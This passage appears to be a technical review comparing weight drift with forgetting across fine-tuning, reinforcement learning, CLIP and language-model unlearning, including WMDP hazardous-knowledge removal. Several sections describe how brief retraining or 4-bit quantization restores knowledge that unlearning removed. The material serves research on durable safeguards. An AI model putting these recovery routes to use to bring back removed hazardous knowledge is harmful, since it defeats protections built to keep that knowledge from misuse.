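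In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 Countdown problems with evolutionary strategies (ES) and with GRPO. After 500 steps, the L2 drift under ES was about 1,000 times that under GRPO. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fell by roughly 10% from its best value under ES and stayed stable under GRPO. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the large, dense ES update.

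Their results are also evidence against a universal rule that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. HellaSwag accuracy fell as this divergence rose under ES, but it stayed stable across an even wider range of KL divergence under GRPO, which included a weak KL penalty.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute the drift explanation. They trained three models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and a fourth on harder mathematics, then tested them on tasks outside the training data. The last two columns of the table below give the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, over five such tasks for the first three models and four tasks for the fourth.

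| Model | Relative L2 drift, GRPO | Relative L2 drift, ES | Accuracy change, GRPO | Accuracy change, ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.0005 | 0.019 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.0010 | 0.042 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.0008 | 0.037 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.0005 | 0.023 | +2.7 | +1.1 |

ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, and the average score on other tasks never fell by more than half a point. GRPO did slightly better in each comparison. When Ba and colleagues allowed 32 attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, ES did better.

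How can a model move so far and change so little? Ba and colleagues cite the account in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which splits the movement under ES into progress on the task and a random walk along directions that hardly affect the reward. The size of the random walk is easy to estimate. With $N$ noisy copies per step and a learning rate of $\alpha$, chance alone moves each weight by about $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$ per step. Steps in random directions partly cancel, so the distance grows with the square root of their number $T$:

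$$\text{typical change per weight} \approx \alpha\sqrt{T/N}.$$

In the experiment by Abdi and colleagues, $\alpha$ was 0.0005, $N$ was 30 and $T$ was 500, which gives a drift of about 0.002 per weight. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, this is an L2 drift of about 80, even if the rewards contain no information. In the experiment described earlier, adding random noise of the same size per weight to the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lowered its MMLU score by only one point. So the random walk could account for most of the distance but little of the harm, although a smaller model may tolerate noise less well.

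Ba and colleagues suspect that the forgetting came from overfitting to 200 examples. This is plausible because the model stopped improving on Countdown at around 200 steps, while its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling long afterward. But the two studies also differ in training task, test and training length, and nobody has yet run ES on small and large training sets under otherwise equal conditions to settle the matter. Either way, the comparison shows that a fortyfold difference in drift between two training algorithms need not mean a large difference in forgetting.

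### Forty-eight runs of CLIP

Weight distance was a much better predictor in a study of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP can sort images into classes it was never trained to recognise by comparing each image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Fine-tuning on one set of images usually damages this ability. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) asked which measurement best predicts the damage.

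The main experiment covered two datasets (satellite images and pets), two methods (full fine-tuning and LoRA), four learning rates and three random seeds, for a total of 48 runs. Retention is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 as a share of the original model's, which was 61.3%. Xia repeated the 48 runs on two further datasets, textures and traffic signs, to check the conclusions. The measurements that need images used a few hundred unlabelled images from the new task.

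The table gives Spearman correlations with retention. A Spearman correlation compares only how two measures rank the runs, so it is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when they are exactly reversed. Embedding drift is the change in direction of the model's final representation of an image. Attention change is the size of the change, in either direction, in how widely the model spreads its attention over the parts of an image.

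| Measurement | Satellite images and pets | Textures and traffic signs | Textures and traffic signs, after the first of six epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with the original model | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| embedding drift | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| relative weight change | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.94 |
| attention change | −0.84 | −0.73 | −0.94 |

CKA ranked the runs best at the end of training, but its lead over weight change is uncertain. The three seeds of each configuration give similar results, so the 48 runs amount to 16 roughly independent cases. Xia repeatedly drew 16 configurations at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the correlations each time. The correlations varied too much to show that CKA was better than weight change. After one epoch, the two measures did equally well on the new datasets.

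Despite the high correlation, weight change was not a safe basis for choosing a run. Among the texture runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, the run with the smallest weight change retained 23.0% of CIFAR-100 accuracy, while the best retained 86.2%. The likely reason is that weight change was compared across fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and LoRA at $10^{-4}$ reached nearly the same accuracy on textures (71.8% and 71.2%), but retained 21.4% and 85.0% on average, respectively. The run with the smallest weight change seems to be one of the full fine-tuning runs, whose low learning rate kept the distance small.

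Selecting runs by CKA did not always find the one with the best retention either. On satellite images, selecting by CKA gave a run with 50.1% retention, while selecting by embedding drift gave one with 56.9%. A random choice among the equally accurate runs would have averaged 41.2%.

The location of the update also mattered. On satellite images, Xia trained only the last of the model's 12 blocks at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. This changed the weights more than full fine-tuning at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ did, yet the model retained 83.8%, compared with 22.3% after full fine-tuning. Training only the last block leaves the earlier representations intact, whereas full fine-tuning also changes the early blocks, and those changes pass through all the later ones.

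### Why weight distance succeeds in one study and fails in another

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing $R^2$ with a correlation. An $R^2$ of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76, which is fairly close to the 0.84 in the CLIP study. The rest of the disagreement depends mostly on how the runs within a study differ from one another.

Distance can predict forgetting perfectly within each training recipe and still have a mediocre $R^2$ when several recipes are pooled. Suppose forgetting equals the distance the weights have moved under one recipe and three times that distance under another, with the distances in both spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best single curve for the pooled runs is twice the distance, which is wrong for every run whose weights moved and has an $R^2$ of 0.5.

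In the CLIP study, the learning rate varied 33-fold within each combination of dataset and method. On satellite images, full fine-tuning retained 55.0% at the lowest rate and 3.7% at the highest, and the weights moved further as the rate rose. With differences this large, any measurement that grows with the learning rate will put most runs in roughly the right order. The bad choice on textures came when Xia kept only the runs with nearly the best accuracy, which removed many of the easy comparisons between low and high learning rates and left comparisons between recipes.

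ParityMNIST also included a wide range of learning rates, but its five methods trained the network to give different answers, so the same distance could accompany very different changes in prediction. ES and GRPO differ even more, since much of the weight movement under ES is probably noise. Similarly, in the GRPO runs on web pages described earlier, a KL penalty preserved the model's success rate even though the weights moved twice as far.

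Weight distance is therefore most useful for comparing runs of one recipe at different learning rates or lengths. Developers need the most help choosing between objectives, algorithms or sets of layers, where weight distance is least useful.

### What the correlations cannot show

A higher learning rate increases weight distance, KL divergence, representation drift and forgetting, so these would correlate even if none of them caused another. In the CLIP results after one epoch, for example, four very different measurements, including the change in attention, ranked the runs almost equally well, presumably because each mostly reflected the learning rate and the method.

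To identify a cause, an experiment must change one quantity and hold the others fixed. Xia came close to doing this for distance by averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, which exactly halves the L2 drift without changing the direction of the update. The comparison between RAFT and standard fine-tuning lacked this kind of test. On satellite images, averaging the weights raised mean retention over three seeds from 43.9% to 90.8%, and accuracy on the new task was still 94.5%.

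Halving the distance thus removed 84% of the drop in retention. The quadratic formula predicts 75% when the gradient term is zero, which is reasonable agreement because accuracy need not follow the loss exactly. Along a fixed direction, distance controls the damage. But the mixing also brings the model's representations and predictions closer to the originals, so the experiment does not show which of these changes matters. As Xia notes, this means it does not establish that representation drift causes forgetting.

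The evidence that KL divergence causes forgetting is mixed. Training on Shenfeld and colleagues' oracle labels reduced both KL divergence and forgetting, as their rule predicts. But when Chen, Razin and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, forgetting stayed about the same, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. When Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty to fine-tuning on KUP, the IFEval score of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 65.8% to 69.8%, but that of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68.1% to 64.9%. Before fine-tuning, the two models had scored 80.7% and 85.3%, respectively.

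These results need not contradict each other. GRPO trains on the model's own answers and keeps KL divergence low anyway, so removing the penalty changes little. In fine-tuning on documents, the penalty conflicts with learning to predict the text word for word. The oracle labels avoid this conflict because they change what the network has to learn. Penalties on the distance between features, which a later section covers, have the same problem when the new objective needs to change the features that must stay fixed.

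## Weight distance and utility in unlearned language models

*Distance Is Not Enough*, by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, provides the most detailed figures on drift in unlearned language models, although its aim was to predict which models would relearn forgotten material after brief further training. Siddiqui and colleagues had linked resistance to relearning with larger L2 drift in image classifiers, but Chen and colleagues suspected that the location of the changes matters more. Because they measured drift, utility and relearning in every model, their results also show how drift relates to lost ability.

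The researchers made Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct unlearn hazardous computer-security knowledge from WMDP. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU make dense updates. Selective pruning instead sets whole neurons to zero if they are more active on forget-set text than on retain-set text. The researchers' own method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), removes individual weights by a similar rule.

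### Drift beside utility

Chen and colleagues did not make the following comparison between drift and utility. Averaged over the three forget sets, NPO moved the 3B model's weights by 1.506 and left its utility at 0.663, close to the retrained model's 0.658. Gradient ascent moved the weights less, by 1.363, but left utility at only 0.384. In the 1B model, selective pruning produced a drift of 120.6 and a utility of 0.486, while NPO produced a drift of 0.748 and almost the same utility, 0.487.

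Pruning moves the weights this far because setting a weight to zero changes it by its full magnitude. Removing 5% of the 1B model's feed-forward weights would produce this drift if a typical removed weight had a magnitude of about 0.019. By comparison, NPO changed a typical weight by about 0.00002.

The averages hide large differences between forget sets. Each cell below gives drift, then utility.

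| Method | 1B, 1% | 1B, 5% | 1B, 10% | 3B, 1% | 3B, 5% | 3B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent | 0.36; 0.594 | 0.94; 0.002 | 1.31; 0.000 | 0.58; 0.667 | 1.47; 0.484 | 2.04; 0.000 |
| gradient difference | 0.31; 0.587 | 0.61; 0.467 | 0.77; 0.442 | 0.50; 0.661 | 1.05; 0.562 | 1.26; 0.529 |
| NPO | 0.35; 0.595 | 0.82; 0.464 | 1.07; 0.402 | 1.03; 0.655 | 2.02; 0.662 | 2.56; 0.674 |
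| RMU | 0.28; 0.556 | 0.75; 0.551 | 1.26; 0.577 | 0.88; 0.660 | 2.27; 0.665 | 3.08; 0.667 |
| selective pruning | 121.7; 0.456 | 119.8; 0.504 | 120.1; 0.499 | 192.3; 0.588 | 191.7; 0.590 | 191.8; 0.587 |
| retrained model | 2.78; 0.598 | 2.98; 0.598 | 3.26; 0.593 | 4.76; 0.663 | 4.99; 0.660 | 5.28; 0.651 |

(The three NPO drifts at 3B average 1.87, not the published 1.506, and RMU's average 2.08, not 1.488. The utilities do match their published averages, so the contrast between NPO and gradient ascent is probably larger than the summary suggests.)

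Two of the 3B models had almost the same L2 weight drift but very different utility. Gradient ascent on 10% of the authors moved the weights by 2.04 and destroyed all utility, while NPO on 5% moved them by 2.02 and did no visible harm. The retrained models moved further than any model with a dense update and kept their utility.

Across the twelve dense updates at each model size, the Spearman correlation between drift and utility is −0.70 for the 1B model but +0.22 for the 3B model. With gradient ascent and gradient difference, larger forget sets came with more drift and more damage in both models. NPO followed the same pattern in the 1B model. In the 3B model, NPO and RMU did no measurable damage however far the weights moved, so those updates could not be ranked by damage and compared with drift.

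Within a single method, such as FRP, drift can track the loss of utility well. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of feed-forward weights that FRP removed from the 1B model from 0.5% to 10%, drift rose from 61 to 178 and utility fell at each of the nine steps, from 0.544 to 0.143. But at a drift of about 121, utility was 0.366 with FRP and 0.499 with selective pruning, though the FRP model had also forgotten more.

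The larger Qwen model, which originally scored 78.8% on MMLU, shows a similar pattern. Gradient difference moved its weights by an L2 distance of 507 and left the score at 72.6%, while gradient ascent moved them by 289 and left it at 27.0%, close to guessing. Random noise that moved the weights by 404 left the score at 74.0%.

### FRAG: where the update falls

Chen and colleagues propose that forgetting lasts if the update falls on weights that forget-set text uses more than retain-set text does. Their score for this is the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG). Let $W_{ij}$ be the original weight from input $j$ to output $i$ of a layer, and let $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ be the typical size of input $j$ on forget-set and retain-set text. Each weight has two importance values,

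$$\mathcal F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j}, \qquad \mathcal R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $D_{ij} = (\Delta W_{ij})^2$ for the squared changes, the score is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(\mathcal F, D) - \cos(\mathcal R, D),$$

where each cosine treats the values from all scored layers as one long list. Doubling an update leaves FRAG the same, so the score ignores distance completely.

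In the two-word network, the forget-set prompt is $(1, 2)$ and the retain-set prompt is $(2, 3)$. The edit that raised the weight from $-1$ to $0$ acts on the first input, which is twice as large on the retain-set prompt. Its first-layer FRAG is −0.04. Raising the neighbouring weight from 1 to 1.5 also lowers word A's probability on the forget-set prompt to 0.5, but this edit acts on the second input and has a FRAG of +0.19. It also does less harm, lowering A's probability on the retain-set prompt from 0.95 to 0.82, whereas the first edit lowers it to 0.73.

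The argument that FRAG predicts relearning is based on gradients. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ contains the factor $x_j$, so training on retain-set text can hardly change a weight whose input is close to zero on that text, and an edit to such a weight should survive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is weaker when the training data include forget-set text, which activates those inputs again.

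They tested this harder case by training unlearned models for one pass over both sets. They measured relearning by the rise in extraction strength, which is 1 minus the smallest share of an answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. If it must be given 15 of 20 tokens, the extraction strength is 0.25. The comparison covered 30 healthy checkpoints from every method except gradient ascent. A negative Spearman correlation means a higher score went with less relearning.

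| Checkpoints | L2 drift | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| all 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| 24, without FRP | −0.10 | −0.74 |
| 12 from the 1B model, without FRP | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| 12 from the 3B model, without FRP | +0.13 | −0.71 |

Drift therefore predicted relearning poorly, but FRAG's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. The study lists both scores for each checkpoint. Correlations recalculated from those scores match the drift values in the table's last two rows exactly, but the FRAG correlations are only about −0.3 in both rows. Rounding in the listed scores is too small to explain the gap. One part of the study describes the importance term as $|W_{ij}|\,x^f_j$, without the division by $x^r_j$, so the published correlations may come from another version of the score.

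FRAG also does little to distinguish dense updates from one another, as Chen and colleagues state. Multiplied by 100, its values lie between −0.002 and 0.016 for gradient difference, NPO and RMU, compared with 0.2 to 5.8 for the pruned models. In the 3B model, RMU has a higher average FRAG than NPO (0.007 against 0.002), but its extraction strength rose by 0.70 after the attack and NPO's by only 0.20. FRAG does separate pruned models from dense ones, but L2 drift does so just as well, since it is over 100 for the pruned models and under 4 for the dense ones.

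FRAG is more useful for recognising untargeted changes. The noise that moved Qwen's weights by 404 only lowered its accuracy on the hazardous questions from 58.3% to 56.2%, so the model had little to relearn. FRP moved the weights about as far, by 443, but lowered that accuracy to 42.9%. FRAG was 0.39 for the noise and 9.2 for FRP.

However, a high FRAG does not mean high utility. On Qwen, FRP had the highest FRAG but an MMLU of 66.8%, below the noisy model's 74.0%.

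### Rounding can undo a small update

Small updates have another weakness: compressing the model can remove their effects. To quantize weights to $N$ bits, a common procedure takes a group of weights, sets a step size, and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of it:

$$Q(w) = s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight in the group is 0.08, the step is 0.01 with 4 bits and about 0.0006 with 8.

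In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights of models that had unlearned the MUSE texts. Models trained with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the forget-set knowledge before 4-bit rounding and 83% after. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. The table shows their results for the news articles.

| Model | Forget-set knowledge, before → after 4-bit rounding | Retain-set knowledge, before → after |
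|---|---|---|
| original | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| retrained | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| gradient ascent with a KL retain loss | 27.1 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 45.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 25.4 | 0.0 → 27.9 |
| NPO with a KL retain loss | 36.6 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 48.8 |

Rounding restored the lost utility along with the forgotten articles. Both models trained with a retain loss then scored about as well on the retain set as the rounded original. Yet rounding moves weights much further than unlearning usually does. With a step of 0.01, it shifts a typical weight by about 0.003, over a hundred times the change that gradient ascent made in the Llama-3.2 models. The unlearned models were therefore probably much further from the original after rounding than before it.

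Zhang and colleagues explain that a small update leaves most weights within the same rounding interval, so the rounded unlearned model nearly equals the rounded original. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation. A weight close to a boundary can still cross it. If weights are spread evenly within their intervals, a change of $\delta$ crosses a boundary with probability $\delta/s$, where $s$ is the rounding step. With the steps above, the probability for a change of 0.000025 is 0.25% at 4 bits and 4% at 8 bits. Even 8-bit rounding would then cancel 96% of the changes, yet the forgetting persisted after it, so the number of cancelled changes cannot be the whole explanation.

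Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, blame curvature instead. When they moved an unlearned model's weights in random directions, forgetting deteriorated quickly while the retain loss stayed fairly flat. On this view, rounding pushes the model out of a narrow region where forgetting holds. However, a flat retain loss does not explain why utility returned. Their remedy adds rounding errors to the most sensitive weights during training and updates only selected layers. With it, gradient ascent with a KL retain loss scored 33.0 on the forget set and 38.9 on the retain set after 4-bit rounding, compared with 50.9 and 45.8 without it.

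Later experiments reproduced the recovery in some settings but not others. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books from 0 to 49 after NPO with a KL retain loss, but lowered it from 11 to 8 after RMU. In *DurableUn* (2026), gradient difference produced the most complete forgetting of TOFU answers, with a forget-set score of 0.008. Rounding multiplied that score by 19 but barely changed retain-set accuracy.

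Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, tested gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, as Zhang and colleagues had in 2024, but got a different result. Verbatim recall of the books was zero both before and after 4-bit rounding, whereas in the 2024 experiments rounding had raised it from 13.0 to 75.6. The training settings evidently matter as much as the method. Several other models in the 2026 study had forgotten little, so rounding could not restore much.

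One proposed remedy is to make larger changes to fewer weights and accept more drift in those weights. Abitante and colleagues trained LoRA adapters at a higher learning rate and merged them into the model before rounding. This raised utility after rounding from 50.2 to 58.1 for NPO with ordinary retain training on the books.

Concentrating an unlearning update in selected layers does not always protect it from rounding. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, changed only layers with large forget-set gradients relative to their retain-set gradients. They propose measuring the share of edited weights whose rounded value changes, which is more informative here than L2 drift. On a scale from 0 to 10, their method left a memorisation score of 1.24 in Llama-3.2-1B, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 2.44. With NPO and retain training, the score rose from 2.06 to 3.68.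 The selective method still had the lower score after rounding, but its score rose by a larger proportion.

Whether 4-bit rounding restores forgotten knowledge also depends on the unlearning task. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rounding raised an NPO-unlearned model's score for forgotten book knowledge from 2.1 to 30.3. After NPO on WMDP biology, rounding left accuracy at 28% on the hazardous questions and 46% on MMLU, so it restored neither the knowledge nor the lost utility.

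Larger updates may be the reason. When Chen and colleagues made Zephyr-7B unlearn WMDP computer security, the L2 drift was 26.8 for NPO and 4.7 for RMU, which changed matrices in only three layers. Both work out to about 0.0003 per changed weight, over ten times the change in the TOFU experiments with gradient ascent. A change of 0.0003 is 3% of a 4-bit quantization step of 0.01, and the smaller TOFU change is a similar share, 4%, of an 8-bit step. But these figures come from different models and forget sets, and nobody has tested the explanation by varying only the size of the update.

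### The utility test can change the verdict

Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using two groups of utility tests. One group consisted of multiple-choice exams, including MMLU. The other required written answers: IFEval for following instructions and GSM8K for school mathematics. By their account, NPO and RMU had similar utility on the multiple-choice tests, but NPO did much worse on the written ones. (On MMLU itself they were not that similar, with 46% for NPO and 60% for RMU.)

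The difference arises because a multiple-choice test compares only the answer letters' scores. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had pushed all four letters' scores close to zero on the hazardous questions, far below those of meaningless tokens. RMU had mostly changed how the four letters ranked. On one question about viruses, both models chose the same wrong letter, but only the RMU model produced readable words when asked to write an answer.

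Multiple-choice tests can also fail to show a method's strengths. DPO, which here trains the model to prefer refusals on forget-set questions, had no clear advantage over methods such as NPO on MMLU, but its scores on IFEval and GSM8K stayed close to the original model's. TAR, which adds tamper protection to RMU, lost much more than RMU on the tests with written answers.

Whether a drift looks harmful can also depend on how utility is measured. Chen and colleagues mark Qwen as degenerate after gradient difference and exclude that model from their ranking, although its MMLU of 72.6% makes a drift of 507 look fairly harmless. They report no test of how well it can still write answers. This is less of a problem for their TOFU results, because TOFU's utility score includes the quality of written answers. But that score covers only questions about authors and world facts, so NPO's 0.663 does not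 show whether the 3B model could still follow instructions or solve mathematics problems.

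## Experiments that change the size or direction of the update

We can learn more about what causes the damage by deliberately changing the update than by comparing finished models. If limiting how far the weights move preserves utility, then that distance, or something it controls, caused part of the damage.

Changing the size or direction of an update usually changes other things too. Limiting how far the weights move also alters the path that training takes, and often means that training achieves less of its goal. This matters most in unlearning, where a model that has forgotten less will usually be less damaged too. A fair test therefore compares updates that produce equal forgetting or leave the model with equal utility.

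### Penalties on weights and on features

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, tested two such limits on CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. The study is from 2023 and concerns ordinary fine-tuning, but it compares a penalty on weight distance with a penalty on feature distance and plots the drift under both. The two losses are

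$$L_{\text{L2-SP}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2,$$

$$L_{\text{LDIFS}} = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\Phi_\theta(x_i) - \Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\|^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the prediction error on the new task, the $x_i$ are its training images, and $\Phi_\theta(x)$ joins hidden representations from several layers into one vector. Preserving only the last layer's representation did little to prevent forgetting.

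L2-SP and LDIFS can penalize the same edit very differently. In the two-word network, raising a first-layer weight from −1 to 0 gives an L2-SP penalty of 1 (with $\lambda = 1$), and so does adding 0.71 to each of two output weights. If LDIFS covers the hidden representation of the retain-set prompt $(2, 3)$, its penalty is 4 for the first edit and 0 for the second, which is harmless.

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on each of ten image tasks. Classification needs a new output layer, which they either built from the class names or trained before fine-tuning, with the rest of the network frozen. They then trained linear probes on the fine-tuned model for the other tasks and compared the probes' accuracy with that of probes on the original model. The figures below are averages over the ten tasks.

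| Output layer at the start | Penalty | Accuracy on the new task | Change on other tasks, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| built from class names | none | 91.9% | −4.4 |
| | L2-SP | 90.8% | −1.6 |
| | LDIFS | 92.0% | +0.5 |
| trained first | none | 91.6% | −2.6 |
| | L2-SP | 90.7% | +0.3 |
| | LDIFS | 91.7% | +0.9 |

Without a penalty, the weights kept moving away from their original values during training. L2-SP kept them closest, and LDIFS fell in between. LDIFS kept the features closest to those of the original model, even on kinds of images that its penalty never covered.

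Limiting the distance therefore prevented most of the forgetting, as did averaging CLIP's old and new weights in the experiments described earlier. But LDIFS moved the weights further than L2-SP and usually caused less forgetting, so distance was not the only cause. L2-SP also restricted learning. On traffic signs with a pretrained output layer, it reached 95.0% accuracy, against 97.8% with LDIFS and 98.5% without a penalty. Mukhoti and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal distance, so their results don't show how much of the remaining difference came from direction.

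LDIFS has to be adapted for unlearning because it holds features fixed on the training text. In unlearning, that text includes the forget set, whose features may have to change. A feature penalty has to cover retain-set text instead, as RMU's retain term does. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) uses such a penalty in a method that also filters each update. When the penalty was removed, the method still worked, but less well. After relearning, accuracy was 51% on hazardous biology questions and 41% on computer-security questions. Both versions stopped at the same limit on damage, so the penalty improved forgetting rather than utility. Sondej and Yang did not test a penalty on weight distance, though Garg and colleagues had already shown with bounded adapters that limiting each weight's movement can preserve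 utility.

*Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a related penalty on the update's direction, which keeps the output of a LoRA adapter perpendicular to the representations of retain-set text. The paper reports more effective unlearning and higher utility than earlier methods on TOFU and WMDP.

### Removing the common directions

Sondej and Yang's filter addresses an overlap between unlearning updates, which they measured in Llama-3.2-1B. The update that makes the model forget that Paris is the capital of France has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for forgetting that Madrid is the capital of Spain. For unrelated facts, such as that salt contains sodium, the similarity is about 0.1. Much of the Paris update evidently acts on what all sentences about capitals have in common.

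For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product $g a^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. CIR finds the directions that many forget-set tokens share and removes them from both vectors before multiplying them. For the input, it first removes the direction $\hat m$ of the average and then the leading principal components $v_1, \dots, v_k$:

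$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat m)\,\hat m, \qquad a'' = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot v_i)\,v_i.$$

Sondej and Yang remove 24 components from the inputs and 36 from the output gradients, and recalculate these components after each pass over the forget set.

A two-dimensional example shows how the filter affects damage and distance. Suppose a score is the dot product of two weights with an input. The forget-set prompt has the input $(3, 1)$ and a retain-set prompt has $(3, 0.2)$. The first coordinate represents what the prompts share, so the common direction is $(1, 0)$. Each update in the table lowers the forget-set score by exactly 1. In the middle row, the filter shrinks the common part of the gradient to a tenth of its size instead of removing it.

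| Update | Change in the weights | L2 drift | Change in the retain-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain gradient | $(-0.30, -0.10)$ | 0.32 | −0.92 |
| common part shrunk to a tenth | $(-0.16, -0.53)$ | 0.55 | −0.58 |
| common part removed | $(0, -1)$ | 1.00 | −0.20 |

Filtering reduces the damage but makes the weights move about three times as far for the same drop in the forget-set score. The gradient is the direction that changes this score most per unit of distance, so any other direction needs a longer step. The difference in distance is even larger at equal damage. If the retain-set score may change by only 0.20, the plain update can have a length of 0.07 and lowers the forget-set score by 0.22, while the filtered update has a length of 1 and lowers it by 1.

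Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with hazardous facts from WMDP. They stopped unlearning when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Within that limit, neither gradient difference nor Circuit Breakers lowered accuracy by more than one point, so Sondej and Yang let these two methods raise the loss by 3%. They then retrained every model for 100 epochs on other facts of the same kind. CIR still reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the better of the other two methods on biology and 30 times as much on computer security.

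These ratios are unstable because the competing methods barely reduced accuracy after relearning. The conference abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* gives them as 30 and 6. The comparison also changes several things at once, since CIR used MLP Breaking as its forget loss and the other methods used their own. CIR rescales each unlearning step to a fixed size, so the filter changes only the step's direction. But the runs differed in length, and Sondej and Yang don't report the total drift.

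In 50 runs, relearning reversed the forgetting that occurred after the loss on the retain data had risen by 0.1%, but not the forgetting that occurred before. Letting CIR continue to a 1% rise in the Wikipedia loss made the forgetting only slightly more durable. In the small classifiers of Siddiqui and colleagues, by contrast, increasing the distance from the original model made forgetting last. In a language model, moving the weights further is apparently not enough if they move in directions that retraining can reverse.

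### Shrinking them at equal KL divergence

A later method provides a cleaner test of direction. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, add up the forget-set gradient of each feed-forward matrix without applying it, and then split the total into its singular directions. They shrink the component along each of the 512 strongest directions $v_i$ according to its singular value $\lambda_i$:

$$\text{new component} = \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i} \times \text{old component},$$

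where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 values. The strongest directions almost vanish, while the weakest of the 512 and all those outside them stay as they were. RepSelect does this on the input and output sides of the matrix and then changes the weights in a single step.

Sondej and colleagues compared methods at matched utility by stopping each one when the model's KL divergence from the original on Wikipedia text reached 0.01. They tested three models on five forget sets, including hazardous knowledge, facts about real people, and tendencies such as flattery. In all 15 combinations, RepSelect reduced the probability of unwanted answers, measured after relearning, at least four times as much as the best of five other methods. For hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability per token was 3.8% after RepSelect, 14.8% after NPO, and 16.8% without unlearning. RepSelect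 lowered that model's MMLU score from 64.0% to 63.8%, and the other models' scores by at most half a point.

The most informative comparison removes only the shrinking. For each version, Sondej and colleagues searched for the step strength that fit the KL budget. Without the shrinking, gradient ascent failed to unlearn within that budget. In another test, they confined the update to one band of components at a time. Updating weaker components generally led to deeper forgetting and less relearning, although for one tendency in Qwen3.5-9B, updating the stronger components led to more forgetting at first. Since KL divergence was the same in these comparisons, the benefit must come from where the update falls.

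However, a large update can do damage even when its direction is good. Sondej and colleagues raised the KL budget in steps to 0.3, in a set-up where the original Llama scored 71.3% on MMLU. RepSelect's score stayed between 68.7% and 70.4% up to a budget of 0.03, then fell to 61.4% at 0.1 and 49.4% at 0.3. The other methods stayed between 68% and 72% throughout. So at the same large KL divergence on Wikipedia text, RepSelect lowered MMLU scores more than the other methods did, though it also made the model forget far more.

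Sondej and colleagues' measurements fit poorly with their claim that the weak directions are specific to the forget set. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest directions carry 4.3 times as large a share of the variance on forget-set text as on retain-set text. The ratio is only 1.4 for the weakest group measured, so the strong directions distinguish the two sets better. A simpler explanation is that retain-set text also varies most along the strong directions. Each of the top ten carries about 13 times as much retain-set variance as each direction in the weakest group, so an equal movement along it disturbs more of what the model should keep.

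The second-order formula for the retain loss leads to the same conclusion. If the gradient term is zero and the curvature along direction $i$ is $k_i$, the update that forgets most for a given rise in the retain loss has components

$$\Delta_i \propto \frac{(\text{forget gradient})_i}{k_i}.$$

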